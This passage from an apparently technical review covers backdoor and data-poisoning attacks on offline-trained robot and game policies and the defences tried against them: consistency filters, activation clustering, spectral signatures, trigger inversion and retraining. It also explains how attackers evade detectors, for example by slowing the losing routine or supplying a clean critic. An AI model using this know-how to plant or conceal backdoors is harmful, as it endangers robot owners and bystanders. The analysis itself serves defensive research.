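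That copy could still be detected with a dynamics model, a network trained on trusted data to predict the next state from the current state and action. The defender runs the model over the suspect dataset and flags transitions where its error is much larger than usual. A forged state can cause a large error in the transition into it, because a reading jumps to the trigger value for no physical reason. It can also cause one in the transition out of it, because the record pairs a bad action with the next state that the original, good action produced. This second error may be small in *CS-GBA*, which reaches its bad actions by small steps away from the recorded ones.

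A reward model works the same way, predicting the reward from the state and action. If the reward comes from a known formula, the defender may be able to recompute it instead. Gong and colleagues replace rewards with the 75th percentile of the dataset, and the algorithm in *CS-GBA* suggests the same value. This check would therefore catch records whose true reward was far below that value but miss those already close to it.

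Both models need trusted data, and a defender with plenty of it could train the policy on that data instead. But a dynamics model can learn from clumsy or random movements, which are much easier to collect than good demonstrations. This makes the check practical for someone who owns the robot and has downloaded the demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues propose a similar filter but didn't test it. It would multiply the estimated probabilities of all the transitions in a trajectory, then discard the least probable trajectories. Multiplying over 1,000 steps hides isolated forged transitions. If the errors in one reading are normally distributed, a transition 4.8 standard deviations out lowers the trajectory's log-probability by about 11.5, while chance moves the total by about 22. Ranking trajectories also can't separate poisoned from clean ones if the attacker has spread the poison evenly over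 all of them. Scoring each transition separately avoids both problems.

The table gives the likely results of these checks on four attacks, inferred from how each attack changes the data. Nobody appears to have run the checks on any of these attacks.

| Attack | Does the next state follow? | Does the reward fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues: trigger, bad action and high reward in random records | No, both into and out of the forged state | Often not |
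| Zhao and colleagues: one reading at its 95th percentile, action moved slightly | No, mainly because of the forged reading | Often not |
| *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*: red patch on some frames, correct actions | Not where the patch appears for a single frame | No reward needed |
| Huang and colleagues: demonstrations really carried out in a simulator | Yes | No reward needed |

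The attack in the last row is the hardest to filter out. Huang and colleagues replaced five of 500 demonstrations, each from a different task. They ran the attacker's behaviour in the simulator, kept only successful runs, and replayed the actions independently to confirm the result. The images, robot states and actions are consistent because the simulated robot performed the recorded movements. A defender would have to check whether each movement carries out the written instruction, and software can't yet be assumed to do that reliably. A person could check 500 short videos in a few days, but nobody could check a million transitions this way.

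The closest thing to a tested data-level defence is smoothing the recorded trajectories before training, which changes them without removing any. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) tries this against a backdoor in simulated driving that is triggered by a pattern of movement by other vehicles. Smoothing helped somewhat, mainly when the attacker's target action was sudden braking, perhaps because it blurs abrupt changes. The paper calls for a more robust defence.

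### A detector that found almost nothing

The attack by Zhou and colleagues is useful here because they ran an anomaly detector on the poisoned data. The attack works on short sequences:

1. It groups similar state-action pairs into clusters, eight of them in the Walker2D experiments.
2. It writes each sequence, usually of five steps, as a series of cluster labels and merges repeated labels, so that a long straight drive becomes a single label.
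3. It counts the resulting patterns and picks the rarest.
4. It changes the states and actions in those sequences by at most 5% of their size, choosing the changes that turn a rare pattern into the most common one possible.

The agent then never trains on the original versions of the rare situations. Altering 1% of the data reduced returns by an average of 83% across four tasks and four algorithms, and by 90% when the attacker clustered features from a trained network instead of the raw data. Because the agent always performs badly, any sensible acceptance test would reject it.

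The detector was GradCon, a 2020 method that looks for inputs that would produce unusual gradients in a network. With 5% of the data poisoned, its precision averaged 7.8%, so about 92 of every 100 records it flagged were clean. Its recall was 24.8%, so it missed about three quarters of the poisoned records. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 12.5%, whereas according to Zhou and colleagues it exceeds 87% on other datasets.

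These figures imply that GradCon flagged about 16% of all records. Flagging 16% at random would have given a precision of 5% and a recall of 16%, so GradCon did a little better than chance. But its precision and recall were almost the same on the clean data, at 7.6% and 24.7%. Those scores presumably refer to the same records before the attack altered them, since precision is only meaningful when there are target records to find. If so, GradCon was detecting the rarity of the chosen sequences, not the tampering.

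It's unclear whether a trigger backdoor is easier to find than changes of at most 5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking sequences for consistency during training but didn't test this. Gong and colleagues tested detectors on a real backdoor, but the detectors use the activations of a network already trained on the poisoned data.

### The cost of false alarms

Most records in a poisoned dataset are clean, so even a good filter flags many of them. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which is far better than GradCon managed. On a million records it would do the following:

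| Poisoning rate | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of flagged records that are poisoned | Poisoned records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% | 100 |

An outlier filter removes unusual records, so its false alarms can do more harm than an evenly spread loss of 5% of the clean data, which would hardly matter. Suppose 2% of the clean records show the robot recovering from a stumble, and the filter flags 60% of them. In a dataset of one million records with 1% poisoned, those are about 11,900 of the 49,500 false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the policy has lost more than half of its examples of recovering from a stumble.

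Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason to worry that deleting rare sequences makes value estimates less accurate. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the dataset contains that state and action. Over a sequence of l steps, the ratio can grow to Cˡ, and their bound on the error in the estimated values grows with it. With C = 2 and five steps, the factor is 32. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller. A defender who deletes everything unusual is also doing much the same thing as one of the poisoning methods they tested, which deleted the rare sequences. That method did less damage than their own attack.

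It would be safer to inspect flagged records before removing any. This is realistic for robot demonstrations. With five poisoned demonstrations among 500, the same filter would flag about 29, including four or five poisoned ones. With a million transitions, a defender could look for a pattern shared by the flagged records, such as the same value for the same reading, and remove only the records that match it.

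### Curating robot demonstrations

Robotics research on filtering demonstrations has grown quickly in 2025 and 2026. *TUCO* (2026) divides the methods into groups that include quality-based methods, which score properties of the demonstration itself, and utility-based methods, which score its value for a target task or a particular policy. The work described here targets clumsy, inconsistent or unhelpful demonstrations, and none of it seems to include a test against deliberate poisoning.

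Several quality-based methods favor smooth movement. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion, which reveal the hesitant corrections of inexpert operators. It needs only the recordings, not test runs. *Learning from the Best* (2026) also measures smoothness, and on one task, keeping only 50 of 300 demonstrations led to a 16% higher success rate.

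An attacker can easily produce smooth movements, for example with a script. If three of those 300 demonstrations were poisoned and all three scored well, keeping the best 50 would raise the poisoning rate from 1% to 6%. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) summarizes a related method, DemInf, as favoring trajectories in which the state and the action share a lot of information. A trigger that reliably predicts an action might raise a trajectory's DemInf score.

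Utility-based methods estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy. *CUPID* (2025) trains a policy on all the data, runs it on the task, and uses influence functions to estimate how each demonstration affected the policy's return. An influence function approximates the effect of removing a training example without retraining. The paper reports that choosing demonstrations by intuitive quality measures sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random. *Quality over Quantity* also uses influence functions but measures each demonstration's contribution to performance differently.

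These methods depend on what happens in the test runs, so if the trigger never appears there, a poisoned demonstration has no visible effect on the return and the method has no basis for removing it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes the closest case to a trigger, a bookshelf task on a real Franka arm. Some of the demonstrations contain a spurious correlation, and a good filter should remove them. However, a spurious correlation tends to cause failures in ordinary test runs, while an attacker can keep the trigger from appearing in them.

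Influence functions might therefore be more useful after an incident. If a robot's owner has a recording of it misbehaving, they could use influence functions to look for the demonstrations that made that behaviour more likely. The recording would contain the trigger, so nobody would have to guess it.

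## Do a trained network's activations reveal which data were poisoned?

A network trained on poisoned data sometimes represents the poisoned records so differently from the clean ones that a simple clustering algorithm can separate them. For offline-trained policies, this has worked in only a minority of cases. On most policies Gong and colleagues tested, the two standard methods probably did no better than chance.

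Activation-based methods need no trusted data, unlike filters based on the Mahalanobis distance or a dynamics model. The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset as it is, then examines the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons output for each record.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first of the two methods for classifiers. One of its examples is a traffic-sign classifier trained on data that include stop signs with a sticker, falsely labelled as speed limits. The trained network classifies both stickered stop signs and real speed-limit signs as speed limits, but it identifies the real ones by the features of a speed-limit sign and the stickered ones by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. That difference should be visible in the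 activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.

They therefore grouped the records by label and split the network's activations for each group into two clusters. On image and text data, poisoned and clean records landed in different clusters more than 99% of the time. Clean classes tended to split into clusters of similar size, so a small cluster suggested that its records were poisoned.

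Gong and colleagues adapted the method to policies:

1. They fed a mixture of triggered and normal observations to a poisoned policy and recorded the output of the last hidden layer.
2. They reduced each set of activations to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. They split the points into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
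4. If a cluster held fewer than 35% of the points, they flagged everything in it as triggered.

This version differs from the original in three ways that probably matter. It doesn't group the records by label first, because a torque has no label. It uses principal component analysis, although Chen and colleagues got better results from independent component analysis. It also keeps three features, while *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) reports that Chen and colleagues kept 10 to 15.

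### Spectral signatures

The second method, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, gives every record an outlier score. If hᵢ is the vector of activations for record i and h̄ is the mean over all records, the score is

scoreᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

where v is the top singular direction of the centred activations, meaning the direction in which they vary most. The defender removes the records with the highest scores and retrains.

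The method assumes that the poison determines v, which requires the mean activations of the poisoned and clean records to be far apart. Suppose a fraction ε of the records is poisoned and the two means are a distance d apart. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. Let σ be the standard deviation of clean activations in the direction where they vary most. If clean activations hardly vary along the line between the means, v points along that line only when d is greater than σ/√(ε(1 − ε)), which is 3.3σ at a poisoning rate of 10% and 10σ at 1%.

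Gong and colleagues removed 1.2 times as many records as were poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know how many records were poisoned, so this made the test easier than real detection. Removing the extra records also meant that even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of only 1/1.2, or 83%, and an F1 score of 0.91.

### Results on BAFFLE's poisoned data

Gong and colleagues applied both methods to policies from all nine offline algorithms on all four tasks, repeating each test five times. The table gives the mean over the nine algorithms, recalculated from the individual results because a few published averages don't match them.

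| Task | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Clustering | 12% | 17% | 0.14 |
| Hopper | Spectral | 9% | 11% | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah | Clustering | 5% | 13% | 0.06 |
| Half-Cheetah | Spectral | 7% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Walker2D | Clustering | 19% | 36% | 0.21 |
| Walker2D | Spectral | 18% | 29% | 0.21 |
| Carla-Lane | Clustering | 39% | 48% | 0.42 |
| Carla-Lane | Spectral | 20% | 26% | 0.22 |

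Flagging records at random gives a precision equal to the share of tested records that are poisoned. Gong and colleagues don't state that share. The natural guess is 10%, the poisoning rate of the datasets, and the results offer some support for it. Four of the 36 clustering results have a precision of 10.0%, with recalls from 24% to 79%. If the clusters were unrelated to the poison, a 10% share would explain this, because any cluster would be about 10% poisoned whatever its size.

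The guess that 10% of the records were poisoned doesn't quite fit the rule that clustering flags at most 35% of records. For behaviour cloning on Walker2D, clustering had a precision of 10.0% and a recall of 78.9%. If 10% of the records were poisoned, it must have flagged 79% of all records, more than twice the limit. The poisoned share would have to be below 4.4% for this result to fit the rule. Three other clustering results also exceed the limit, but by less. Some spectral results exceed their own stated limit, which is 1.2 times the number of poisoned records. For PLAS-P on Walker2D, the spectral method flagged about five times as many records as were poisoned. It seems more likely that the published procedure wasn't followed in every test than that the poisoned share was so low, so 10% remains the best guess.

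If 10% of the records were poisoned, a detector that flagged every record would have an F1 score of 0.18. Only 10 of the 36 clustering results and 10 of the 36 spectral results beat that. Both methods averaged close to chance on Hopper and below it on Half-Cheetah. If the poisoned share were instead 4%, the 12% precision on Hopper would be three times what chance would give, but 88 of every 100 flagged records would still be clean.

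A score of zero means different things for the two methods. Clustering scores zero if neither cluster is small enough to flag, so some of its zeros may only mean that it flagged nothing. The spectral method always flags some records, yet in 13 of the 36 tests none of them were poisoned. A random choice among thousands of records would almost never miss every poisoned one. The poisoned records must therefore have had unusually low outlier scores, perhaps because they sat close together near the middle of the range along v. If so, the network did represent them distinctively, but the method missed them because it flags only extremes.

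### Nine policies, one poisoned dataset

Results on the driving task vary very widely around their average, although all nine policies learned from the same poisoned data, with the same white patch as the trigger.

| Algorithm | Return without the trigger | Clustering F1 | Spectral F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 420 | 0.94 | 0 |
| CQL | 419 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Behaviour cloning | 400 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
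| BCQ | 221 | 0 | 0 |
| TD3+BC | 49 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| AWAC | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| BEAR | 22 | 0 | 0.05 |
| SAC | −16 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| PLAS-P | −34 | 0.12 | 0 |

For CQL, clustering found every poisoned record with no false alarms. It was also nearly perfect for IQL, where the spectral method found nothing, so the information was in the network but only clustering extracted it. The trigger harmed IQL less than any other policy, with a 9.1% loss from the 20-step trigger. Evidently, a trigger can show up clearly in a network's activations without making the policy drive much worse.

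Clustering does not seem to need a policy that has learned its task well. It worked on the three best driving policies, but also on the TD3+BC policy, which drives badly. On Walker2D, it scored only 0.01 for AWAC, which walks well, and 0.53 for IQL, whose return was half of AWAC's.

A defender who holds the dataset can train one algorithm for the scan and deploy another. Averaged over the four tasks, clustering had an F1 score of 0.51 with CQL, 0.46 with IQL, and no more than about 0.25 with any other algorithm. CQL and IQL are therefore sensible first choices, but their averages exaggerate how well they would do on a new task, because these are the best two of nine, chosen after seeing the results. Both also did poorly on Half-Cheetah, where CQL scored zero and IQL 0.14.

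### Why do the methods fail so often?

Gong and colleagues suggest that the white patch is easier to detect because it differs so much from the pixels around it, whereas the robot triggers are ordinary velocities. Zhang, Ding and colleagues similarly say in *AdvDoor* that existing methods easily detect patch triggers in image classification. Gong and colleagues' explanation fits the task averages, but it can't explain why clustering scored 1.0 for CQL and zero for BCQ on the same patch, or why it scored 0.82 for CQL on Walker2D, where the trigger was three median velocities.

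The lack of labels is probably a bigger problem. Sorting traffic signs by label removes most of the ordinary variation, so a group of stickered signs within one class stands out. A walking robot's activations vary with the phase of its stride, and k-means may split the data by phase instead of by whether it was poisoned. For a hopping robot, the two clusters could be time in the air and time on the ground. Each cluster would then contain about the same share of poisoned data, which is the pattern behind the results with exactly 10.0% precision.

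*Stop-and-Go* (2020) tried to work around the lack of labels when testing a backdoored traffic controller trained by online reinforcement learning. For the spectral test, it split 80,000 genuine and 800 triggered samples by whether the controller accelerated or slowed down. The triggered samples still lay within the genuine distribution in both groups. However, two groups are a crude substitute for labels, and the attack was designed to keep its triggers close to genuine data.

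Clustering failed on that controller as well. The silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other, was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data. Based on their image and text data, Chen and colleagues suggested treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15. By that standard, the genuine traffic data would be classed as poisoned too. Control data can evidently form two clear clusters without being poisoned, so thresholds from image classifiers shouldn't be applied to it. Gong and colleagues report no results for policies trained on clean data, so it isn't known how often their 35% rule would raise a false alarm.

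Continuous actions cause a further difficulty. The stickered stop signs all have the same false label, so their activations in the last hidden layer must all produce the same output. In Half-Cheetah, the attacker's bad action comes from a weak policy and changes with the state, so the activations for triggered records must produce many different sets of six torques, which would tend to spread them out. An attack that always teaches the same action should be easier to find. The attack on Car Racing, where a red patch makes the policy accelerate, would be a good test, because the policy chooses among five actions and a defender could run the original method on the records for each action.

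It also matters which network the defender examines. Gong and colleagues refer only to the penultimate layer of "the agent's network". For algorithms that also train a critic, the critic may be the better place to look. To fit the forged rewards well, it must assign a bad action a high value when the trigger is present and a low value when it is absent, which requires detecting the trigger. BCQ generates actions with one network and selects among them with another, so it isn't obvious which network's penultimate layer to use. A defender could easily examine all of these networks, but nobody seems to have compared them.

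Part of the weakness is in the methods themselves, which are unreliable even on images. Tan and Shokri put a white 4 × 4 square on 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Filtering and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 1.5% with spectral signatures and 1.9% with activation clustering. But *PiDAn* (2022) found that spectral signatures removed less than half of the poisoned images from the much larger ILSVRC2012 and less than 30% from a set of German traffic signs, and the retrained networks still had their backdoors. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) planted several backdoors at once, as might happen in a dataset with many contributors, and every defence it tested failed in some setting. Spectral signatures did best overall on CIFAR-10 but failed on the traffic signs.

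### Checking a suspicious cluster

A defender can check the 35% rule's result by looking at what is in each cluster. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the images in a cluster. With the poisoned driving data, the average of a correctly flagged cluster would show a white patch in the top-left corner. In a robot dataset, the flagged records would all have the same three velocities.

They also propose retraining without the suspicious cluster and using the new network to classify the excluded records. If its predictions mostly differ from their labels, the cluster is probably poisoned. This should adapt quite well to policies. The defender would compare the new policy's actions with the recorded ones. In data like BAFFLE's, they should differ sharply, because a policy trained without the trigger would not have learned to run backwards. The method would fail against a clean-label attack. It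 also requires a second training run and only helps if the clustering separated the poison.

Even a good detection result may leave some poisoned records behind. Detection on the TD3+BC driving policy had a recall of 91.4%, which would leave 860 of the 10,000 poisoned records in the full dataset of 100,000. Gong and colleagues didn't test poisoning rates below 10%, so it's unclear whether a backdoor would survive with so few poisoned records.

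### Later policies

Nobody seems to have published a later test of either method on an offline or imitation-learned policy. Zhao and colleagues didn't try an activation-based detector on their 2026 attack, although their reasoning suggests that one might work. They chose a trigger that the network could easily recognise, and clustering depends on a distinctive trigger. But detection could be harder because they poison half as many records, and those records may already be outliers.

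Syeda and Elmahallawy tested their backdoor for vision-language-action policies against STRIP, a detector from 2019, and two other checks, but not against clustering or spectral signatures. The attack by Huang and colleagues would be harder to detect with either of those two methods because only 1% of the demonstrations are poisoned and the attacker controls the fine-tuning. Tan and Shokri showed that such an attacker can train a classifier to represent poisoned and clean inputs almost identically, which defeats both methods. A defender who has the demonstrations can avoid this by training their own network and scanning its activations instead.

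There is some evidence that triggers have a detectable effect inside modern robot policies. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that their poisoned vision-language-action policies depended on a small, compact part of the image when the trigger was present. They used this to monitor policies during deployment, but not to search training data. To find poisoned demonstrations this way, a defender would have to tell triggers apart from the ordinary objects that a policy also attends to.

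## Can the trigger be recovered from the finished policy?

Someone who has a policy but not its training data can sometimes recover the trigger by searching for it, and several groups have done this in simulated games. The search usually needs a simulator. Only one published test seems to cover policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, and it found triggers in 2 of 36 agents.

Defenders can try to recover the trigger through a search called trigger inversion. They look for a small change to the input that reliably makes the policy behave abnormally, then judge whether that change is unusually small or unusually harmful. They need the second step because small input changes can disrupt clean networks too.

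### Neural Cleanse and the single target

The best-known inversion method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), and works on image classifiers. For each label t, it looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

Σ ℓ(t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over clean images x, f is the classifier, and ℓ is small when f labels the altered image t. The second term is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalized. The result is the smallest patch that makes f label any image t.

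The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the mask sizes. In a clean classifier, they are usually similar. If an attacker has taught the network to classify anything with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, a sticker-sized patch is enough to reach that label, while every other label still needs a large change. A label is suspicious if its mask size is more than two scaled median absolute deviations below the median.

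All of this depends on the attack having one target label. A defender could treat each action in a simple game as a label, but Half-Cheetah's actions are continuous torques, which can't be listed this way. The attack in *BAFFLE* also has no single target action, which Gong and colleagues give as the reason the method did so badly on their agents. Out of nine poisoned agents for each task, it identified one on Walker2D, one on Carla-Lane, and none on Hopper or Half-Cheetah.

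Mask size is probably a poor statistic for such robots anyway. A patch covering 1% of an image should hardly affect a clean classifier, but a clean policy with only 17 inputs may well change its action when somebody overwrites two or three of them.

### Searching for an opponent's moves

In two-player games, the trigger can be a sequence of moves by the opponent. One simulated humanoid makes some odd but legal movements, and the backdoored one falls over. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, published in 2023, train a second agent to find these movements:

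1. The searching agent plays against the suspect for a few steps (10 for humanoids, 40 for four-legged "ants"). Its reward at each step is the negative of the suspect's reward.
2. It then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards. A triggered agent takes a while to fail, but it keeps failing even against an opponent that does nothing.
3. If the suspect humanoid falls, or the suspect ant's total reward is abnormally low, the searching agent earns a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise it pays a penalty of 1,000. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard online algorithm, then updates it.

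For ants, "abnormally low" means at least four scaled median absolute deviations worse than the median of 500 runs against an idle opponent. The search requires only the ability to run the suspect policy, not access to its weights.

These suspect agents are closer to offline-trained policies than most in this literature, because the attacker trained them by imitation on a mixture of winning and deliberately losing play. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents for each game and classified all of them correctly, but they had to repeat the search from many random starting conditions. In the hardest cases, a single search found a trigger 11.6% of the time for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a defender would need 38 independent searches for a 99% chance of finding a trigger.

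*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained searcher with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries sequences of moves in the simulator and concentrates on branches where the suspect agent has already done badly. The suspect agents here also learned by imitation, from 2,000 benign and 500 poisoned episodes. With at most 1,000 episodes per search, the tree search found a trigger in 99.7% of searches on humanoids and 94.6% on ants, while Guo and colleagues' method succeeded in 60.9% and 59.5%. Purely random moves succeeded in 58.6% of searches on ants, so training the searcher in the older method gained practically nothing there. The tree search reported no triggers in benign agents.

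A harder test in *Plan2Cleanse* used a simulated mobile network in which a malicious phone sends the trigger to the policy that manages the base stations. When the backdoor responded to almost every trigger, the tree search and the older method each found it in about 94% of searches. When the backdoor rarely responded, the tree search found it in 73.5% of searches and the older method in 12.1%.

### Following the critic

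Most robots have no opponent, and the trigger is a change to what they observe. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD* (2023), look for this change with the help of the critic. The attacks they consider give the agent a very high reward for taking the bad action when the trigger is present. A critic trained on those rewards should therefore overvalue triggered states, and a defender can look for the perturbation Δ that raises its estimates the most:

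max over Δ of E[Σ π(a | s + Δ) Q(s + Δ, a)]

The average is over the states the policy visits, and the sum is over actions. Extra terms in the objective favour perturbations that are small and form a dense patch. The search treats the critic as a fixed scorer and doesn't use its gradients, which makes it less likely to find a perturbation that fools only the critic.

A clean policy also yields some perturbation, but that one should help the agent or do nothing, because its critic learned from honest rewards. The defender therefore runs the policy with and without Δ and computes

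φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / largest possible difference in return

A value of −0.9 or below counts as a backdoor. The test applies Δ at every step, so it can't miss a correctly recovered trigger by applying it only at harmless moments.

The experiments covered nine attack scenarios in Atari games, StarCraft battles and two-player contests. Each scenario had five backdoored and five clean policies, mostly trained by online reinforcement learning. The F1 score was 1.0 in one of the StarCraft scenarios and 0.909 in the Atari game Qbert, which corresponds to one false alarm. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one humanoid tries to get past another, it was 0.667, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. Judging policies by the size of the perturbation worked worse, scoring 0.571 on Qbert, 0.347 on StarCraft and 0.263 on You-Shall-Not-Pass even with a carefully tuned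 threshold.

The threshold of −0.9 is also meant for policies that are nearly optimal without the trigger. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the backdoored policies won 52.8% of games normally and 16.5% with the trigger, a drop of only 36 percentage points. *BIRD* recommends a different threshold for weaker agents, but a defender has to choose it without knowing what a clean agent would do. Defenders would face this problem often, since many offline-trained policies are mediocre.

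A critic trained on data poisoned as in *BAFFLE* may not lead the search to the trigger. The forged reward is only the 75th percentile of the ordinary rewards, and it affects a single step. A Half-Cheetah agent with a return of 4,700 earns about 4.7 points per step, so with a typical discount factor of 0.99 the critic's estimate is around 470. A forged reward one point higher than the original raises that estimate by about 0.2%. Readings that suggest the robot is already running fast would probably raise it more, so the search would move towards those instead. Offline critics also make large errors on unfamiliar inputs, so the search might raise a false alarm on a clean agent by finding a perturbation that the critic rates highly but that makes the robot fall. A policy trained by behaviour cloning has no critic to guide the search.

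### Working backwards from failures

If the trigger has already appeared in use, the defender can look for it in recordings of the failures. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, assume that the policy is running in an environment where an attacker sometimes shows the trigger, and that no clean simulator is available. They recover the trigger in two stages:

1. They fit a model that predicts each episode's outcome from its steps and gives every step a weight. The steps with the highest weights in failed episodes are the ones most likely to contain the trigger.
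2. For those steps, they learn a mask that hides as much of the observation as possible while leaving the policy's action unchanged. Whatever the mask has to leave visible is driving the action. Its average value becomes the recovered trigger.

Yuan and colleagues apply the repair to any policy, with no test statistic for deciding whether it has a backdoor. They report that the repair does little or no harm to clean policies. They do discard a recovered pattern that covers too much of the observation, and give 5% as an example limit.

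The recovered triggers matched the real ones closely, with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.998 across seven environments. In Pong, *Neural Cleanse* scored 0.27 on the same measure. The recovered triggers still scored 0.978 in Pong when recovery used only 20 failed and 180 successful episodes. Recovery took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and retraining took another five.

### Retraining with the recovered trigger

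The obvious repair is to retrain the policy with the recovered trigger present, using the true rewards, so that it learns to act normally. This can fail because the recovered trigger is rarely identical to the real one. In *BIRD*, such retraining raised the win rate in StarCraft with the trigger present from 1.3% to only 6.7%.

The remedy is to reset part of the network before retraining. The defender feeds in the recovered trigger, finds the 10 to 30 most active neurons, and sets their weights to zero. The real trigger tends to activate many of the same neurons, so the reset damages the real backdoor even if the recovered trigger is inexact. The defender then retrains the policy with PPO, penalising departures from its earlier behaviour in clean states. With the reset, the StarCraft win rate with the trigger present rose to 90.7%. Fine-tuning in the clean environment without a known trigger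 left all nine backdoors working.

Yuan and colleagues also retrain with PPO and a similar penalty, but in the environment where the attacker is still active. They use the recovered trigger to tell clean states from triggered ones, so they know where the policy should keep its old behaviour.

The table gives returns for the Atari games and win rates for the two-player contests. The trigger is present at every step in the *BIRD* rows and at random steps in the *SHINE* rows. The two papers also measured Breakout on different scales.

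| Method and task | Triggered, before | Triggered, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BIRD*, Breakout | 8 | 269 | 298 | 320 |
| *BIRD*, Space Invaders | 19 | 543 | 610 | 529 |
| *BIRD*, You-Shall-Not-Pass | 16.5% | 46.7% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| *BIRD*, Run-To-Goal (ants) | 22.5% | 43.1% | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| *SHINE*, Breakout | 16.4 | 28.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| *SHINE*, Space Invaders | 108 | 833 | 685 | 835 |
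| *SHINE*, You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17.9% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| *SHINE*, Run-To-Goal (ants) | 16.2% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.9% |

Part of the improvement in the lower half comes from extra training in an environment that contains the trigger. When Yuan and colleagues retrained without using the recovered trigger, the Space Invaders score still rose from 108 to 639. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the same retraining reached only 27.8%, so knowing the trigger mattered much more there.

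Independent support for these repairs is mixed. *Plan2Cleanse* re-tested the method from *BIRD* on Breakout, where it raised the triggered score from 16.3 to 19.9 but lowered the clean score from 22.9 to 19.9. The averages and standard deviations reported after the repair are identical with and without the trigger, which would be odd for two separate tests. *Plan2Cleanse* also couldn't reproduce the gains in *SHINE*, even with the official code and after exchanging emails with that paper's first author. *Plan2Cleanse* was promoting a competing method, but a failure after that much effort is still a reason to treat the lower half of the table as unconfirmed.

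Retraining with a badly recovered trigger can make a policy worse. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the clean Breakout score fell from 22.9 to 8.2 after retraining with the trigger recovered by *Neural Cleanse*. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 22.3 to 12.7.

Guo and colleagues finish their repair with behaviour cloning. They take the episodes in which the discovered moves made the agent fail, use the simulator to find better actions for those moments, and replace the original actions with them. They then train the agent to imitate the corrected episodes along with some normal ones. In their own tests, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by at least 3% in win rate. In the *Plan2Cleanse* re-test on humanoids, it raised the win rate against a triggering opponent from 34.7% to 39.7%, less than half of the way to a benign agent's 47.0%.

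### Attackers who know the method

Guo and colleagues built an attack that evades their own detector. The attacker makes the hidden losing behaviour a little slower, checks whether the detector's search still finds a trigger within 5,000 iterations, and repeats. After 10 to 13 rounds, the detector missed the backdoor in all four games.

Guo and colleagues reply that evading the detector made the attack much weaker. It became at least 19.6% less effective, and in three of the games the triggered agent failed hardly more often than a benign one. The triggered agent also took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, which gives a human supervisor more time to step in. This is a fairly good answer for those three games, but in the fourth the attacker kept a useful backdoor that the detector missed. A larger network might also recover some of the lost effectiveness, because Guo and colleagues attribute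 the loss partly to the network's limited memory, which makes a long losing routine hard to learn.

Both *BIRD* and *SHINE* considered a trigger that changes position from step to step, but neither group could make the attack work well. In Space Invaders it reduced the score from 580 to 510, or to 445 when the attacker wanted the agent to take a particular action. In Pong it reduced the agent's performance by 30.3% with a particular target action and 1.2% without one. Chen and colleagues expect *BIRD* to handle a moving trigger because its search can already produce a different perturbation for each state. *SHINE* looks for one fixed mask by default, but Yuan and colleagues describe how a defender could compute a separate mask for each state. Neither group had a strong moving-trigger attack to test this on. A defender's failure to build one is weak evidence that nobody can. Moving triggers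 are also natural on real robots, since a workshop object like those that Zhang and colleagues used as triggers won't always occupy the same pixels in a camera image.

Another attack in *BIRD* keeps the network's weights small so that the backdoor neurons don't stand out when the defender chooses which to reset. The repair still raised the triggered Space Invaders score from 170 to 512, with a clean score of 563. A more worrying possibility, which *BIRD* discusses in its supplement, is that the attacker supplies a clean critic with the policy. The search for the trigger would then have no signal to follow. A buyer who gets both networks from the same unknown source has no reason to trust the critic more than the policy.

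Yuan and colleagues tested an all-black trigger, which is difficult for their method because the method hides parts of an image by setting them to zero. Filling the hidden parts with average pixel values instead solved the problem. They didn't test an attack designed to mislead their explanation stages. The only published attack they found on such explanations targets gradient-based methods, and their stages aren't gradient-based. They leave stronger attacks to future work.

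### What the searches take for granted

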